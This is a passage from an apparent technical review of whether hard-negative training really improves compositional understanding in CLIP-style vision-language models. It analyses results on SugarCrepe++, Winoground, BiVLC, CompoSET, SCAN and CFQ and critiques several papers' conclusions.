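Kamath and colleagues tested CLIP and seven models that earlier researchers had trained with hard negatives. The table shows four of those seven, followed by two that Kamath and colleagues trained themselves. SVLC makes its hard negatives by replacing words in captions. DAC-LLM and DAC-SAM use SVLC's hard negatives and add new captions. A language model writes the new captions for DAC-LLM, and a captioning model writes them from segments of the image for DAC-SAM. All figures are percentages.

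| Model | Replace: ordinary | Replace: augmented | Replace: brittleness | Swap: ordinary | Swap: augmented | Swap: brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 60.5 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 26.4 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 | 72.4 | 61.6 | 20.8 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 21.6 |
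| DAC-SAM | 86.9 | 55.9 | 32.5 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 25.6 |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 74.3 | 60.5 | 25.1 |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 73.2 | 61.1 | 22.9 |

On replaced words, DAC-LLM leads CLIP by 26 points in ordinary accuracy but by only 2 points in augmented accuracy. People had little trouble with the items. Two annotators agreed on the correct ranking for 97% of sampled replacements and all sampled swaps.

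The same percentages can be used to calculate how often the hard positive beats the hard negative. Detecting edits doesn't help in this comparison, because both captions are edited. DAC-LLM's ordinary accuracy exceeds its augmented accuracy by 38.7 points, so on 38.7% of items the hard negative scores below the original caption but above the hard positive. Brittleness counts both this order and its reverse, and it is 40.1%, so the reverse order occurs on 1.4% of items. The hard positive therefore beats the hard negative on 50.3% of items (the augmented accuracy of 48.9% plus 1.4%), which is no better than chance. The same calculation gives about 55% for CLIP.

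DAC-LLM became much better at telling an original caption from a false edit, but no better at telling a true edit from a false one. A perfect edit detector built on CLIP's scores, with a very large λ, would have an ordinary accuracy of 100%, an augmented accuracy of about 55% and a brittleness of about 45%. DAC-LLM's figures are fairly close, at 88%, 49% and 40%. SVLC shows the same pattern, scoring the hard positive above the hard negative on about 52% of items.

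The choice of synonyms might partly explain the errors. Some are rare words, such as "ebony" for black and "sapphire" for blue, and some make strange captions, such as "ingesting woman" for a woman who is eating. Two substitutions, "within" for "in" and "in" for "wearing", make up 60% of the relation items. A model could fail such items because its vocabulary is weak. But CLIP was tested on the same synonyms, and its accuracy is only about 6 points lower when the hard positive replaces the original caption, compared with 37 points lower for DAC-LLM. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain why training widened the gap so much. Training might have made the model more likely to reject captions with unusual words, but that would itself be a way of detecting edits.

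### Swaps and other exceptions

Five of the seven earlier trained models had higher augmented accuracy than CLIP on replacements, and six of the seven did on swaps. Across the two tests, brittleness rose in 10 of 14 comparisons and fell in the other four, though Kamath and colleagues write that it increased in almost all cases.

Simple edit detection doesn't explain the swap results. CLIP scored the hard positive above the hard negative on 60% of swap items, NegCLIP on about 69%, and DAC-LLM on about 72%. These gains are nearly as large as the gains in ordinary accuracy. A fixed penalty on edited captions would lower both scores equally and produce no gain.

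This still doesn't prove that the models compared the captions with the picture. "The open door and the crouched cat" reads just like an original caption, while "the open cat and the crouched door" is absurd. The text-only model Vera easily beat CLIP on these ARO items, and reversing the order of two sensible phrases should make little difference to its scores. A model can therefore do well on both comparisons by choosing the more plausible sentence, without using the picture. This older weakness of ARO remains, even though the hard positives in the swap test show that the models don't simply reject every edited caption.

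Kamath and colleagues also argue that oversensitivity spreads from one kind of edit to the other, but the evidence is thin. Models trained on replacements average 23.2% brittleness on swaps, against 21.7% for CLIP. Models trained on swaps average 20.7% on replacements, below CLIP's 23.2%. The evidence that models learned to spot edits is strong for SVLC and DAC-LLM on replaced words, and much weaker elsewhere.

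### Training on true edits as well as false ones

If the fault lies in training data where every edit is false, adding true edits should help. Kamath and colleagues made such edits, called hard positives, by having the language model LLaMA-2 either replace a word in a COCO caption with a synonym or reverse two phrases joined by "and". They made the hard negatives with CREPE's rules. Each of the 591,753 captions got one hard positive and one hard negative, which brought the training set to 1,775,259 examples. The loss still pushed hard negatives away from the image, and a new term kept hard positives close to the original captions.

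The model trained on both hard positives and hard negatives reached an augmented accuracy of 58.0% on replacements and 61.1% on swaps, about 11 points above CLIP on each. A fairer baseline is the model that Kamath and colleagues trained on hard negatives only, which scored 55.7% and 60.5%. Adding hard positives therefore gained 2.3 points on replacements and 0.6 on swaps. Their effect on replacements looks larger in the comparison between true and false edits, where accuracy rose from about 58% to 64%. Ordinary accuracy on replacements fell by 5 points, which would be expected if the model relied less on a shortcut that raises scores on the ordinary test.

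Almost all of the improvement on replacements came from attributes. Augmented accuracy rose from 60.8% to 67.7% on attributes but fell from 52.6% to 51.9% on relations. LLaMA-2 had mostly replaced nouns, sometimes adjectives and rarely relations, which seemed to explain the difference, but the results hardly changed when Kamath and colleagues generated more hard positives with new verbs and prepositions.

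The model also needs both kinds of edit. When trained on hard positives alone, it learned that edits never matter, and its ordinary accuracy on replacements fell to 58.5%, below CLIP's. Loose paraphrases can't replace hard positives. A version of SVLC that also trained on paraphrases had about the same augmented accuracy on replacements as plain SVLC, and its augmented accuracy on swaps was lower, at 45.4% compared with 61.6%.

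What a model learned about one kind of edit did not carry over to the other. A model trained only on swaps, with both true versions (hard positives) and false ones (hard negatives), scored 61.9% on swaps but 51.6% on replacements. One trained the same way on replacements scored 59.0% on replacements but 55.6% on swaps. Neither model had seen hard negatives of the other kind, which could account for some of the weakness. But two earlier models, each trained on one kind of hard negative and no hard positives, did about as well on the kind they had not seen. The swap-trained model scored 50.4% on replacements, and the replacement-trained model scored 57.7% on swaps. Adding hard positives therefore raised the first score by about one point and lowered the second by about two, when both should have risen clearly if the models had learned a general idea of sameness of meaning.

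### SugarCrepe++ and freer paraphrases

Fixed synonyms and reversed phrases cover only a few of the ways to say the same thing. Also in 2024, *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues) extended SugarCrepe with a second correct caption whose wording differs much more from the first. For a picture captioned "A tractor and two boats beside the water", the second caption is "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". The wrong caption, taken from SugarCrepe, puts the tractor and boats "far from the water".

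The language model Mistral 7B wrote the second captions. A second copy of the model, with different instructions, checked whether each caption kept the original meaning and sent failures back for another attempt. Two people then corrected the remaining errors. The benchmark has 4,757 items, covering SugarCrepe's replaced and swapped captions but not those with added objects or attributes. Dumpala and colleagues confirmed that the wrong caption is closer in wording to the original than the second correct caption is. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines similarity of words and grammar, most pairs of original and wrong captions score above 0.75, and most pairs of correct captions score between 0.2 and 0.4.

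In SugarCrepe++, as in the test of Kamath and colleagues, both correct captions must outscore the wrong one, so chance is one in three. A model will nearly always score lower on it than on SugarCrepe, where chance is 50%. It is more informative to check whether a model that beats CLIP on one test also beats it on the other.

Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025) ran several of the trained models on both benchmarks in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*. One of them, TripletCLIP, was trained on hard negative captions generated by a language model and on synthetic images made to match those captions.

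| Model | Replace: SugarCrepe | Replace: SugarCrepe++ | Swap: SugarCrepe | Swap: SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0 | 69.5 | 62.7 | 45.7 |
| NegCLIP | 85.4 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 56.4 |
| TripletCLIP | 88.0 | 73.5 | 69.6 | 43.4 |
| DAC-LLM | 89.4 | 53.7 | 74.6 | 32.2 |

DAC-LLM falls from well above CLIP to well below it, and to chance on swaps. The two benchmarks share their images, original captions and wrong captions, so the difference between a model's two scores is roughly the share of items where the original caption wins and the paraphrase loses. On replacements, this is about 36% for DAC-LLM and 10% for CLIP. Kamath and colleagues found 39% and 15% in their test. The two teams found similar gaps with different paraphrases, so a few awkward synonyms are unlikely to have caused the first result.

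NegCLIP keeps more of its gains. On swaps, it beats CLIP by 14 points on SugarCrepe and by 11 on SugarCrepe++. On replacements, its average lead shrinks from 5 points to 1. Dumpala and colleagues report that on replaced relations, NegCLIP goes from 4 points better than CLIP on SugarCrepe to 4 points worse on SugarCrepe++. Some of NegCLIP's advantage may come from its training on COCO, as Peleg and colleagues warn for models of this kind. Even so, its results on swaps are hard to explain as edit detection, because the second correct caption is further from the original than the wrong one.

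### Other reasons for a low score on SugarCrepe++

A reversal between the two benchmarks can occur without hard-negative training, so it isn't enough to show that such training went wrong. Dumpala and colleagues also tested ALBEF and XVLM, general-purpose image-text models that were not trained on edited captions. Both beat CLIP on all five types of SugarCrepe item and lost to it on all five types of SugarCrepe++ item. On swapped objects, ALBEF scored 63% to CLIP's 59% on SugarCrepe, but 29% to CLIP's 45% on SugarCrepe++.

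One possible cause is the style of the paraphrases. Mistral's version of "A table topped with apples, oranges and bananas" begins "The table stands as a backdrop to a fruitful display". A model used to plain captions might well give that a low score, although it is true and much more than a small edit. SugarCrepe++ therefore measures how far a model depends on familiar wording, whether that means detecting edits or preferring plain captions.

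The benchmark is also weaker when a model sees all the captions at once. Dumpala and colleagues designed each set of three so that a person could find the wrong caption without the picture, because the other two agree in meaning. A dual encoder scores each caption separately, so it can't use this clue. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, received all three captions in one prompt, with the wrong one always first. With the most favourable prompt wording, it identified the wrong caption in 96% of sets with a replaced object and 68% of sets with swapped objects. Those scores may partly reflect comparison between the captions or a preference for the first answer, as well as use of the image.

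### CLoVe: first on one benchmark, last on the other

*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) made the widest comparison, testing 22 dual encoders on both benchmarks. One was the model from *CLoVe* (2024), which fine-tunes CLIP with hard negatives on images with machine-written captions, then merges the result with the original CLIP to preserve its other abilities. *CLoVe* reported considerable improvements in compositionality. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

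| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 78.6 (77.4–79.7) | 65.5 (64.1–66.8) |
| NegCLIP | 83.4 (82.3–84.4) | 67.4 (66.0–68.7) |
| CLoVe | 84.9 (83.8–85.9) | 56.1 (54.7–57.6) |

CLoVe has the highest SugarCrepe score of all 22 models and the lowest SugarCrepe++ score. It scores 6 points above CLIP on SugarCrepe and 9 points below it on SugarCrepe++, and judging by the intervals, luck is unlikely to explain either difference. Delisle and Perona list chance on SugarCrepe++ as 50%, but it is 33.3% under the benchmark's own rule. They seem to have applied that rule, because their score for CLIP is close to 66.3%, the average of the original results under it.

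The two columns cover slightly different material, because only SugarCrepe includes captions with an added object or attribute. Those items are very easy for blind models and may have contributed to CLoVe's lead. But they can't explain why CLoVe does so much worse than the CLIP model it started from when a second true caption is added to the comparison.

Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) take a milder view of hard-negative training in *No Hard Negatives Required*. They say that models trained this way do learn to represent composition, but only within the narrow range of changes produced by the rules that generate the negatives. NegCLIP's results fit this view, since it trained on swaps and kept most of its gain on SugarCrepe++'s swaps while losing ground on replaced relations. DAC-LLM's results fit less well, because it trained on replaced words but can't tell a true edit from a false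 one when words are replaced.

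## What happens when the image changes as well as the caption?

The tests described so far vary only the caption. Hard positives make choosing a caption harder, but no item includes a picture of the scene that the wrong caption describes. These tests therefore can't show whether the image network gives the two scenes different vectors.

Suppose a photograph shows a mug in some grass, and the model has to choose between "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model that always prefers the first caption will pass, even if its image network would produce the same vector for this photograph as for one of grass in a mug. That preference leads to an error only when the test also includes a photograph of grass in a mug.

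### Winoground and the group score

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, introduced a test made of such pairs. Four specialists in vision and language wrote 400 pairs of captions, each pair using the same words in a different order, and searched Getty Images for a photograph to match each caption. The model scores all four combinations of the two images and two captions. Let s₁₂ be the score of image 1 with caption 2, and so on, so that s₁₁ and s₂₂ belong to the correct pairs. Three percentages summarise the results:

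- The image-to-text score is the share of items on which each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one (s₁₁ > s₁₂ and s₂₂ > s₂₁).
- The text-to-image score is the share on which each caption scores higher with its own image (s₁₁ > s₂₁ and s₂₂ > s₁₂).
- The group score is the share on which all four comparisons come out right.

A model that guesses at random passes each direction on one item in four, and passes both, as the group score requires, on one item in six (16.7%). Passing both takes four correct comparisons, so both correct pairs must score higher than both wrong pairs. Four random scores can fall in 24 orders, and the correct pairs take the top two places in 2 × 2 = 4 of them. Multiplying the chances for the two directions would give one in sixteen, which is too low because both directions use the same four scores.

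None of the 19 model versions that Thrush and colleagues tested reached the group score expected by chance. The best had a group score of 14.5%. CLIP scored 30.8% at choosing the caption for an image, 10.5% at choosing the image for a caption and 8.0% for the group. Crowd workers scored 89.5%, 88.5% and 85.5% on the same three measures.

### Why models score below chance

A model that does worse than guessing might seem to have learned the meaning of the captions backwards. A fixed preference is enough to produce the same result. Imagine a model whose score is simply a number for the image plus a number for the caption:

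s = u(image) + v(caption)

For this model, s₁₁ + s₂₂ always equals s₁₂ + s₂₁, because each sum includes u for both images and v for both captions. But passing an item requires both correct scores to exceed both wrong ones, which would make the first sum larger. Its group score is therefore zero, whatever u and v are. This applies to any blind baseline, since its u is the same for every image. Vera, the text-only model that beat CLIP on ARO's attributes, would therefore get zero.

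Real models do combine the image with the caption, but preferences can still drown out what they know. One can split any four scores into their average and three other parts:

s₁₁ = average + A + C + M

s₁₂ = average + A − C − M

s₂₁ = average − A + C − M

s₂₂ = average − A − C + M

A measures the model's bias toward image 1 regardless of the caption, and C measures its bias toward caption 1 regardless of the image. M measures how much higher it scores correct pairings than incorrect ones. By the definitions above, an item passes from image to text when M is greater than |C|, and from text to image when M is greater than |A|. The group score requires both. A caption-only test with image 1 requires only that C + M be positive, so a large enough positive C is sufficient to pass.

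For a dual encoder whose vectors have length 1, M has a simple form:

4M = (f(I₁) − f(I₂)) · (g(T₁) − g(T₂))

If the image network gives both images the same vector, M is zero. If it gives them different vectors, M is positive only when the difference between the image vectors points in broadly the same direction as the difference between the caption vectors. Tests that change only the caption do not check whether these directions match.

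An invented set of scores shows how a model can pair everything correctly and still fail:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Image 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Both images score higher with caption 1, so the item fails both the image-to-text test and the group test. Yet the correct pairs have a higher total score than the wrong pairs, 0.52 to 0.48. M is positive, at 0.01, but C is 0.02.

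This seems to happen often. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) counted an item as correct whenever s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁, a rule that cancels both preferences and has a chance level of 50%. SigLIP-B16, a later dual encoder than CLIP, had a group score of 10.3% on Winoground but got 67% of the items right by this rule. So on more than half of all items, its scores favoured the correct pairing, but a preference for one image or caption outweighed it. A model that tended to favour the wrong pairing would have scored below 50%.

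Whether the group score systematically underestimates models, as Zhu and colleagues conclude, depends on what the models are used for. Their rule requires the two images and two captions to pair off one to one, which can't be assumed when a search engine ranks pictures for a single query. The rule also makes their comparison with people unfair. They report that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, surpassed human performance with 91.4%, but the human score of 85.5% comes from crowd workers who saw one image and one caption at a time. GPT-4.1's ordinary group score was 69.8%, far above the 2022 models but below the crowd workers.

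A fixed preference is easiest to see with opposite words. Delisle and Perona broke down CLIP's results on What's Up, a test of spatial relations between two objects. Choosing between "on" and "under", CLIP was correct 92% of the time when the answer was "on" and 22% of the time when it was "under". It was correct in 91% of cases for "left of" and 11% for "right of". Averaged over all the prepositions, CLIP got about half of the single comparisons right, as a model would by guessing, but its group score was 1.2%.

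Winoground includes similar items, whose two photographs come from the same series and so show the same people in the same setting. Twelve of the 19 models had a group score of zero on these items. Thrush and colleagues took this as a sign that the models always choose the same image or the same caption.

### What else a Winoground item can require

A low M doesn't always mean a failure of composition. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, labelled all 400 items by what they require and found that only 171 test compositionality without some other complication.

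Some of the others require knowledge or common sense. For one, the model must know that a lizard is cold-blooded and a polar bear warm-blooded, and for another it must read the French words for hot and cold. In 38 items, something essential is small, blurred or hidden in the background, and CLIP's group score on these was zero. Other items have strange photographs or awkward captions, such as "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat. Others aren't compositional, because the reordered words form an idiom or a compound such as "banana split".

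Some items also have a caption that partly fits both images, and only a side-by-side comparison shows which it fits better. Diwan and colleagues point out that a perfect judge who saw one image and one caption at a time could fail these items. The rule of Zhu and colleagues is fairer for such items.

To measure how unfamiliar the material is, Diwan and colleagues had CLIP search all 800 captions for each image. The right caption was among the top two in 47.9% of searches. A model that ignored word order could do much better, since it would only need to find the two captions of the right item. CLIP often failed to recognise what the picture was about, which is more basic than working out who was doing what to whom.

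Composition still affects the scores. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only on the items with idioms and compounds, and it scored much lower on the 171 straightforward items. Diwan and colleagues also found that the models' text networks clearly separated paraphrases of one caption from paraphrases of the other, and suggested that the models have trouble combining text with images. That agrees with the later finding that CLIP loses the link between colours and objects when it compares its image and text vectors.

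But Winoground has only 171 usable items, too few to judge a training method reliably. At a score of around 10%, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about 4.5 points either way.

### BiVLC: a picture for every wrong caption

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024), in *BiVLC*, built a much larger test by adding pictures to match SugarCrepe's wrong captions. An image generator produced four candidates for each wrong caption. Annotators chose the best one or rejected all four, and in a second round they removed items in which the generated picture also fitted the original caption. The two rounds removed 61% of the items and left 2,933, each with a photograph, a generated picture and their two captions.

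The table includes three CLIP models that Miranda and colleagues trained themselves. They trained the first on ordinary COCO captions. For the second, they added wrong captions that a language model had written for COCO photographs, using SugarCrepe's instructions. For the third, they used a filtered selection of those wrong captions, together with pictures generated to match them. All figures are percentages.

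| Model | SugarCrepe | Image-to-text | Text-to-image | Group | Group, swaps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 76.6 | 75.8 | 52.4 | 49.1 | 13.7 |
| CLIP + COCO captions | 84.7 | 82.8 | 63.9 | 61.0 | 20.9 |
| NegCLIP | 85.6 | 80.7 | 62.0 | 58.8 | 18.7 |
| CLIP + wrong captions | 93.4 | 78.2 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 20.6 |
| CLIP + wrong captions and their pictures | 89.4 | 88.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 27.9 |
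| People | 98.9 | 90.4 | 93.0 | 86.8 | – |

On BiVLC, NegCLIP gained almost 10 points over CLIP in group score, but plain fine-tuning on COCO gained almost 12, so NegCLIP's gain is not evidence that hard negatives help. The gap of 2 points is too small to show that they did harm, and the COCO model is not a strictly matched control because its settings differed from NegCLIP's.

The model trained on SugarCrepe-style captions beat the COCO model by 9 points on SugarCrepe but lost to it by 3.5 on BiVLC. Separating the image-to-text results by picture shows why. When shown the photograph, for which the human-written caption is correct, this model chose correctly 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the COCO model. When shown the generated picture, for which the edited caption is correct, it chose correctly 83.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the COCO model. The original CLIP scored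 89.5% on the generated pictures, so training on edited captions made the model worse at them.

A penalty on edited captions would produce this pattern, because the model would keep avoiding the edited caption even when the image made it correct. In terms of the split above, the training raised the preference C, and this appeared on SugarCrepe as an improvement in compositionality.

Open CapPa, a model trained to write captions, strongly prefers some captions over others. It scores 90.6% on SugarCrepe, well above every version of CLIP up to NegCLIP, but its group score on BiVLC is 42.0%, below plain CLIP. On BiVLC items where one caption mentions an extra object or attribute, its image-to-text score is 14.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that habitually chooses the shorter caption gets nearly full marks on such items in SugarCrepe, but it fails almost all of them in BiVLC,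 where a second picture matches the longer caption.

Every model in the comparison does worse on text-to-image than on image-to-text, though people do not. Miranda and colleagues trace this partly to the training loss. Training on wrong captions pushes them away from the photograph, but the training data has no wrong pictures to push away from the correct caption. Adding wrong pictures raised how often the model chose the correct picture for the human-written caption from 71.1% to 81.5%. Some of the weakness can also be overcome without training. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that using image crops and caption segments raised the group score of SigLIP 2-Giant on BiVLC by more than 22 points, mostly through better text-to-image results.

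BiVLC has a weakness: one image in each item is a photograph and the other is synthetic, which could give the answers away. To check this, Miranda and colleagues trained classifiers to tell real from synthetic images and text. The better classifier recognised every synthetic image, but matching real images with real text and synthetic with synthetic gave a group score of only 26.4%. The same approach picked the right caption on SugarCrepe 77.7% of the time, slightly more often than CLIP does.

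On swaps, every model in the table is within about 11 points of chance. NegCLIP, which was trained on swapped captions, is 2 points above chance and 2 points below the COCO model. With about 360 swap items, both differences could be noise. Training with generated pictures helped most, but the resulting model's group score on swaps is only 27.9%.

### CompoSET: two pictures that differ in one detail

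In BiVLC and Winoground, the two pictures of an item differ in almost everything. About 97% of their pixels change, and CLIP's vectors for them are only slightly closer than its vectors for two random pictures from the same benchmark. A model may therefore be responding to differences in background, layout or style. These differences might help it match the pictures to their captions, or give it a strong preference for one of the pictures.

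Delisle and Perona's benchmark, CompoSET, keeps the scene fixed. A language model described 80 everyday scenes and proposed changes to them, and an image generator drew each scene and then redrew it with a single change, such as a red tin becoming blue. One of the two researchers inspected every pair and discarded 22% of the attempts. The remaining 1,776 edits are of 16 types and change about 8% of the pixels on average. Each comes with short, medium and long captions. A separate check of 300 pairs found an unintended change in two of them.

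All 22 dual encoders scored below chance. The best, a large version of SigLIP-2, had a group score of 13.9% (95% confidence interval 12.4 to 15.5%, adjusted for the many items that share a scene). The same model scored 49.5% on BiVLC. CLIP scored 4.4%.

The split into A, C and M may explain why the scores are so low. CLIP's vectors for two versions of a CompoSET scene have an average cosine of 0.986, compared with 0.609 for two unrelated scenes, so the difference between the vectors is about a fifth as long. This shrinks M and the image preference A, but not the caption preference C, which depends on the difference between the captions. C should therefore cause most of the errors, and it affects the image-to-text direction. All 22 models indeed did worse from image to text than from text to image, the reverse of the pattern on Winoground and BiVLC. The best model scored 24.5% from image to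 text and 29.6% from text to image, where chance is 25%.

Delisle and Perona's results don't establish their conclusion that recent progress in dual encoders is likely an artifact of how earlier benchmarks were designed. A smaller visual difference makes the task harder for any model, including one whose earlier gains were genuine, and the newer encoders still improve on CLIP, scoring up to 13.9% compared with its 4.4%. CompoSET also isn't purely a test of composition. About four-fifths of its edits change one thing instead of swapping two, and CLIP's group score is only 5.9% when the edit replaces an object with another that has the same use, such as a cup with a bowl. Those errors are mostly failures to recognise a small part of a crowded scene.

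### Changing one colour and exchanging two

The most informative part of CompoSET compares two types of edit in the same set of scenes. One type changes a single object's colour, so that "a red metal tin" becomes "a blue metal tin". A model can get this right by detecting that the picture now contains more blue. The other type swaps the colours of two objects, so that "a red tin next to a blue bottle" becomes "a blue tin next to a red bottle", and the model has to match each colour to the right object.

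When a single colour was changed, the 22 models' group scores ranged from 17.2% to 52.4%. When colours were exchanged between objects, DreamLIP scored 18.6% and the other 21 models scored 5.8% or less. Every model also scored higher on changes of material than on exchanges of material, though these scores were much lower throughout. Since the scenes and the attribute are the same, unusual photographs or unfamiliar objects cannot easily explain the gap. These models can partly recognise colours but mostly fail to match them to the right objects.

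Delisle and Perona go further and say that scores this far below 16.7% mean the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment, but this doesn't follow, because a model that always prefers the same caption for both pictures also scores zero. They explain low group scores on What's Up in this way themselves. To show that the encoders prefer the wrong assignment, one would have to show that s₁₁ + s₂₂ is smaller than s₁₂ + s₂₁ on most items. On ColorSwap, an older test with exchanged colours but less similar pictures, SigLIP-B16 gave the correct assignment the larger sum on 88% of items, although its group score was 30.3%.

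### Did NegCLIP's training carry over?

Delisle and Perona also claim that training on hard-negative captions does not transfer to tests that change the image. Their evidence is that NegCLIP scores 7.0% on CompoSET, while another version of CLIP, trained without hard negatives, scores 7.8%.

The proper baseline for NegCLIP is the CLIP B/32 row in the CompoSET results, which comes from OpenAI's original release. NegCLIP began as OpenAI's CLIP B/32, and Miranda et al. and Gandhi et al. both list it as a fine-tuned B/32 model. CLIP B/16 LAION-2B is the wrong comparison because it learned from a different collection of about two billion images and divides each image into patches a quarter of the size, so it takes in more detail.

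| Model | CompoSET | One colour changed | Two colours exchanged | BiVLC | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 4.4 | 20.4 | 2.2 | 47.2 | 7.5 |
| NegCLIP B/32 | 7.0 | 30.6 | 3.2 | 55.3 | 8.0 |
| CLIP B/16 LAION-2B | 7.8 | 29.9 | 1.9 | 53.3 | 8.2 |

Contrary to the claim that gains don't carry over, NegCLIP's training did help on some tests with two images. NegCLIP scored 2.6 points higher than the model it started from on CompoSET and 8.1 points higher on BiVLC. (Delisle and Perona's BiVLC figures are a few points lower than those of Miranda and colleagues for both models.) The confidence intervals for the CompoSET scores don't overlap, even when widened by the largest correction Delisle and Perona found necessary for shared scenes. NegCLIP also beats the LAION model on BiVLC. CLoVe, which came last on SugarCrepe++, is about a point above CLIP on both CompoSET and BiVLC. Winoground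 is the only test where NegCLIP's gain is too small to distinguish from luck.

It is unclear whether the hard negatives caused NegCLIP's gains. NegCLIP was also trained on COCO photographs with their ordinary captions, and none of the 22 models in the CompoSET comparison had that training alone. On BiVLC, where such a control exists, the control gained at least as much as NegCLIP. Delisle and Perona's claim that text-side hard negatives do not transfer could therefore still be right, although the comparison they offer is not evidence for it.

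The results for each type of edit support the same conclusion. NegCLIP's hard negatives include captions with two adjectives swapped, so colour swaps are the edit closest to its training. Its score on those rose by 1 point, well within the margin of error, while its score on single changed colours rose by 10. Its scores on swapped materials, positions and roles also stayed between 0 and 3%. Gandhi and colleagues found something similar with captions alone. NegCLIP was 3.3 points better than CLIP at recognising a single object, attribute or relation in a short sentence, but it lost slightly more of its accuracy when the same detail appeared in a full caption (3.0%, compared with 2.3% for CLIP).

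## Does the same thing happen in tests that use only text?

Before ARO existed, researchers had seen gains on one text-only test of compositionality disappear on another, but usually for a different reason. NegCLIP was trained on captions made by much the same rules as those in ARO, whereas the text methods mostly changed the model itself, and each change suited the test its designers were working on.

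### SCAN and the missing combinations

Many of those designers worked on SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. It contains more than 20,000 commands in simple English, each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. "Turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. A small grammar generates all the commands from a few verbs and modifiers such as "twice", "around" and "after". The model must write out the whole sequence, and one wrong action makes the answer wrong, so guessing scores about zero.

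Ordinary networks score close to 100% when the commands are split randomly into training and test sets. A compositional split includes every word in training but holds back some of the combinations. In the best-known one, "add jump", the training commands include "walk twice" and "run around left", but "jump" appears only by itself. The test commands include "jump twice" and "jump around left". *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) reports scores of 0.0% for an LSTM with attention, an older kind of network that reads words one after another, and 1.0% for a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Other splits hold back "around right" or reserve the longest commands for the test.

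Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) point out in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* that the training data does not strictly require a model to answer "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. The split tests whether a model applies the rule that a person would infer.

A model can also do well on SCAN without much understanding of structure. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) notes that a model can move a pointer along the command and translate word by word, and that SCAN does not reveal this. The paper also suggests that SCAN can make a model look worse than it is. It added one sentence with an invented word, "I am daxy", to the training data for English-to-French translation. A recurrent network then translated 70.8% of new "daxy" sentences correctly, although the same kind of network got only about one in eight of SCAN's "add jump" commands right.

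### How CFQ chooses its splits

SCAN has many splits, and a model can do well on one and fail another. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) used a measurement instead of choosing between splits. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people and companies behind them. A program generated the questions from rules, and the model has to translate each one into SPARQL, a database query language.

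The method treats each rule as an atom and each combination of rules as a compound. In a small example, the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The two sets contain the same atoms but different compounds.

Let pₖ be the share of compound k among all the compounds in the training set, and qₖ its share in the test set. Then

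compound divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 · qₖ^0.9

Compound divergence is 0 if the two sets use every compound equally often and 1 if they have no compound in common. Keysers and colleagues give less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside a particular larger one, to avoid counting the same thing twice. Atom divergence uses the same formula with both exponents set to 0.5.

Because the exponents are unequal, compound divergence depends more on whether a compound occurs in training at all than on how often it occurs. Suppose the test uses two compounds equally often. If training contains only the first, the divergence is 0.46. If the second makes up 1% of training, the divergence drops to 0.13. With equal exponents, it would drop only from 0.29 to 0.23.

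Keysers and colleagues then searched for the split with the highest compound divergence, while keeping atom divergence at 0.02 or less. The resulting maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits of CFQ have a compound divergence of about 0.70, compared with zero for a random split. They also made MCD splits of SCAN, with a compound divergence of about 0.73. Three standard networks did worse as compound divergence rose.

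### What happened to a method that had nearly solved "add jump"

CGPS, which Yuanpeng Li and colleagues published in 2019, keeps two representations of every word. One ignores the rest of the command and determines which action the model writes, so "jump" always gives JUMP. The other depends on context and determines only which word the model attends to next. A verb that the model has seen only on its own can therefore replace any other verb in a command, as the "add jump" test requires.

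Furrer and colleagues tested CGPS on the MCD splits of both datasets. They also tested T5, a Transformer that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text. All figures are percentages.

| Model | SCAN, "add jump" | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.0 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 17.8 |
| CGPS | 98.8 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| T5-small without pretraining | 1.4 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
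| T5-small | 84.1 | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| T5-base | 99.5 | 15.4 | 31.2 |

The tests in the first two columns use the same commands and actions, and differ only in which commands are in the training set. CGPS scored almost 99 points higher than the LSTM on "add jump" but 4 points lower on the MCD splits. On CFQ, CGPS did worse than every general-purpose network in the comparison.

Furrer and colleagues found that CGPS fell even further behind at moderate levels of compound divergence than on the MCD splits of SCAN. If CGPS had a general advantage that the MCD splits were too hard to show, it should have done better at those moderate levels.

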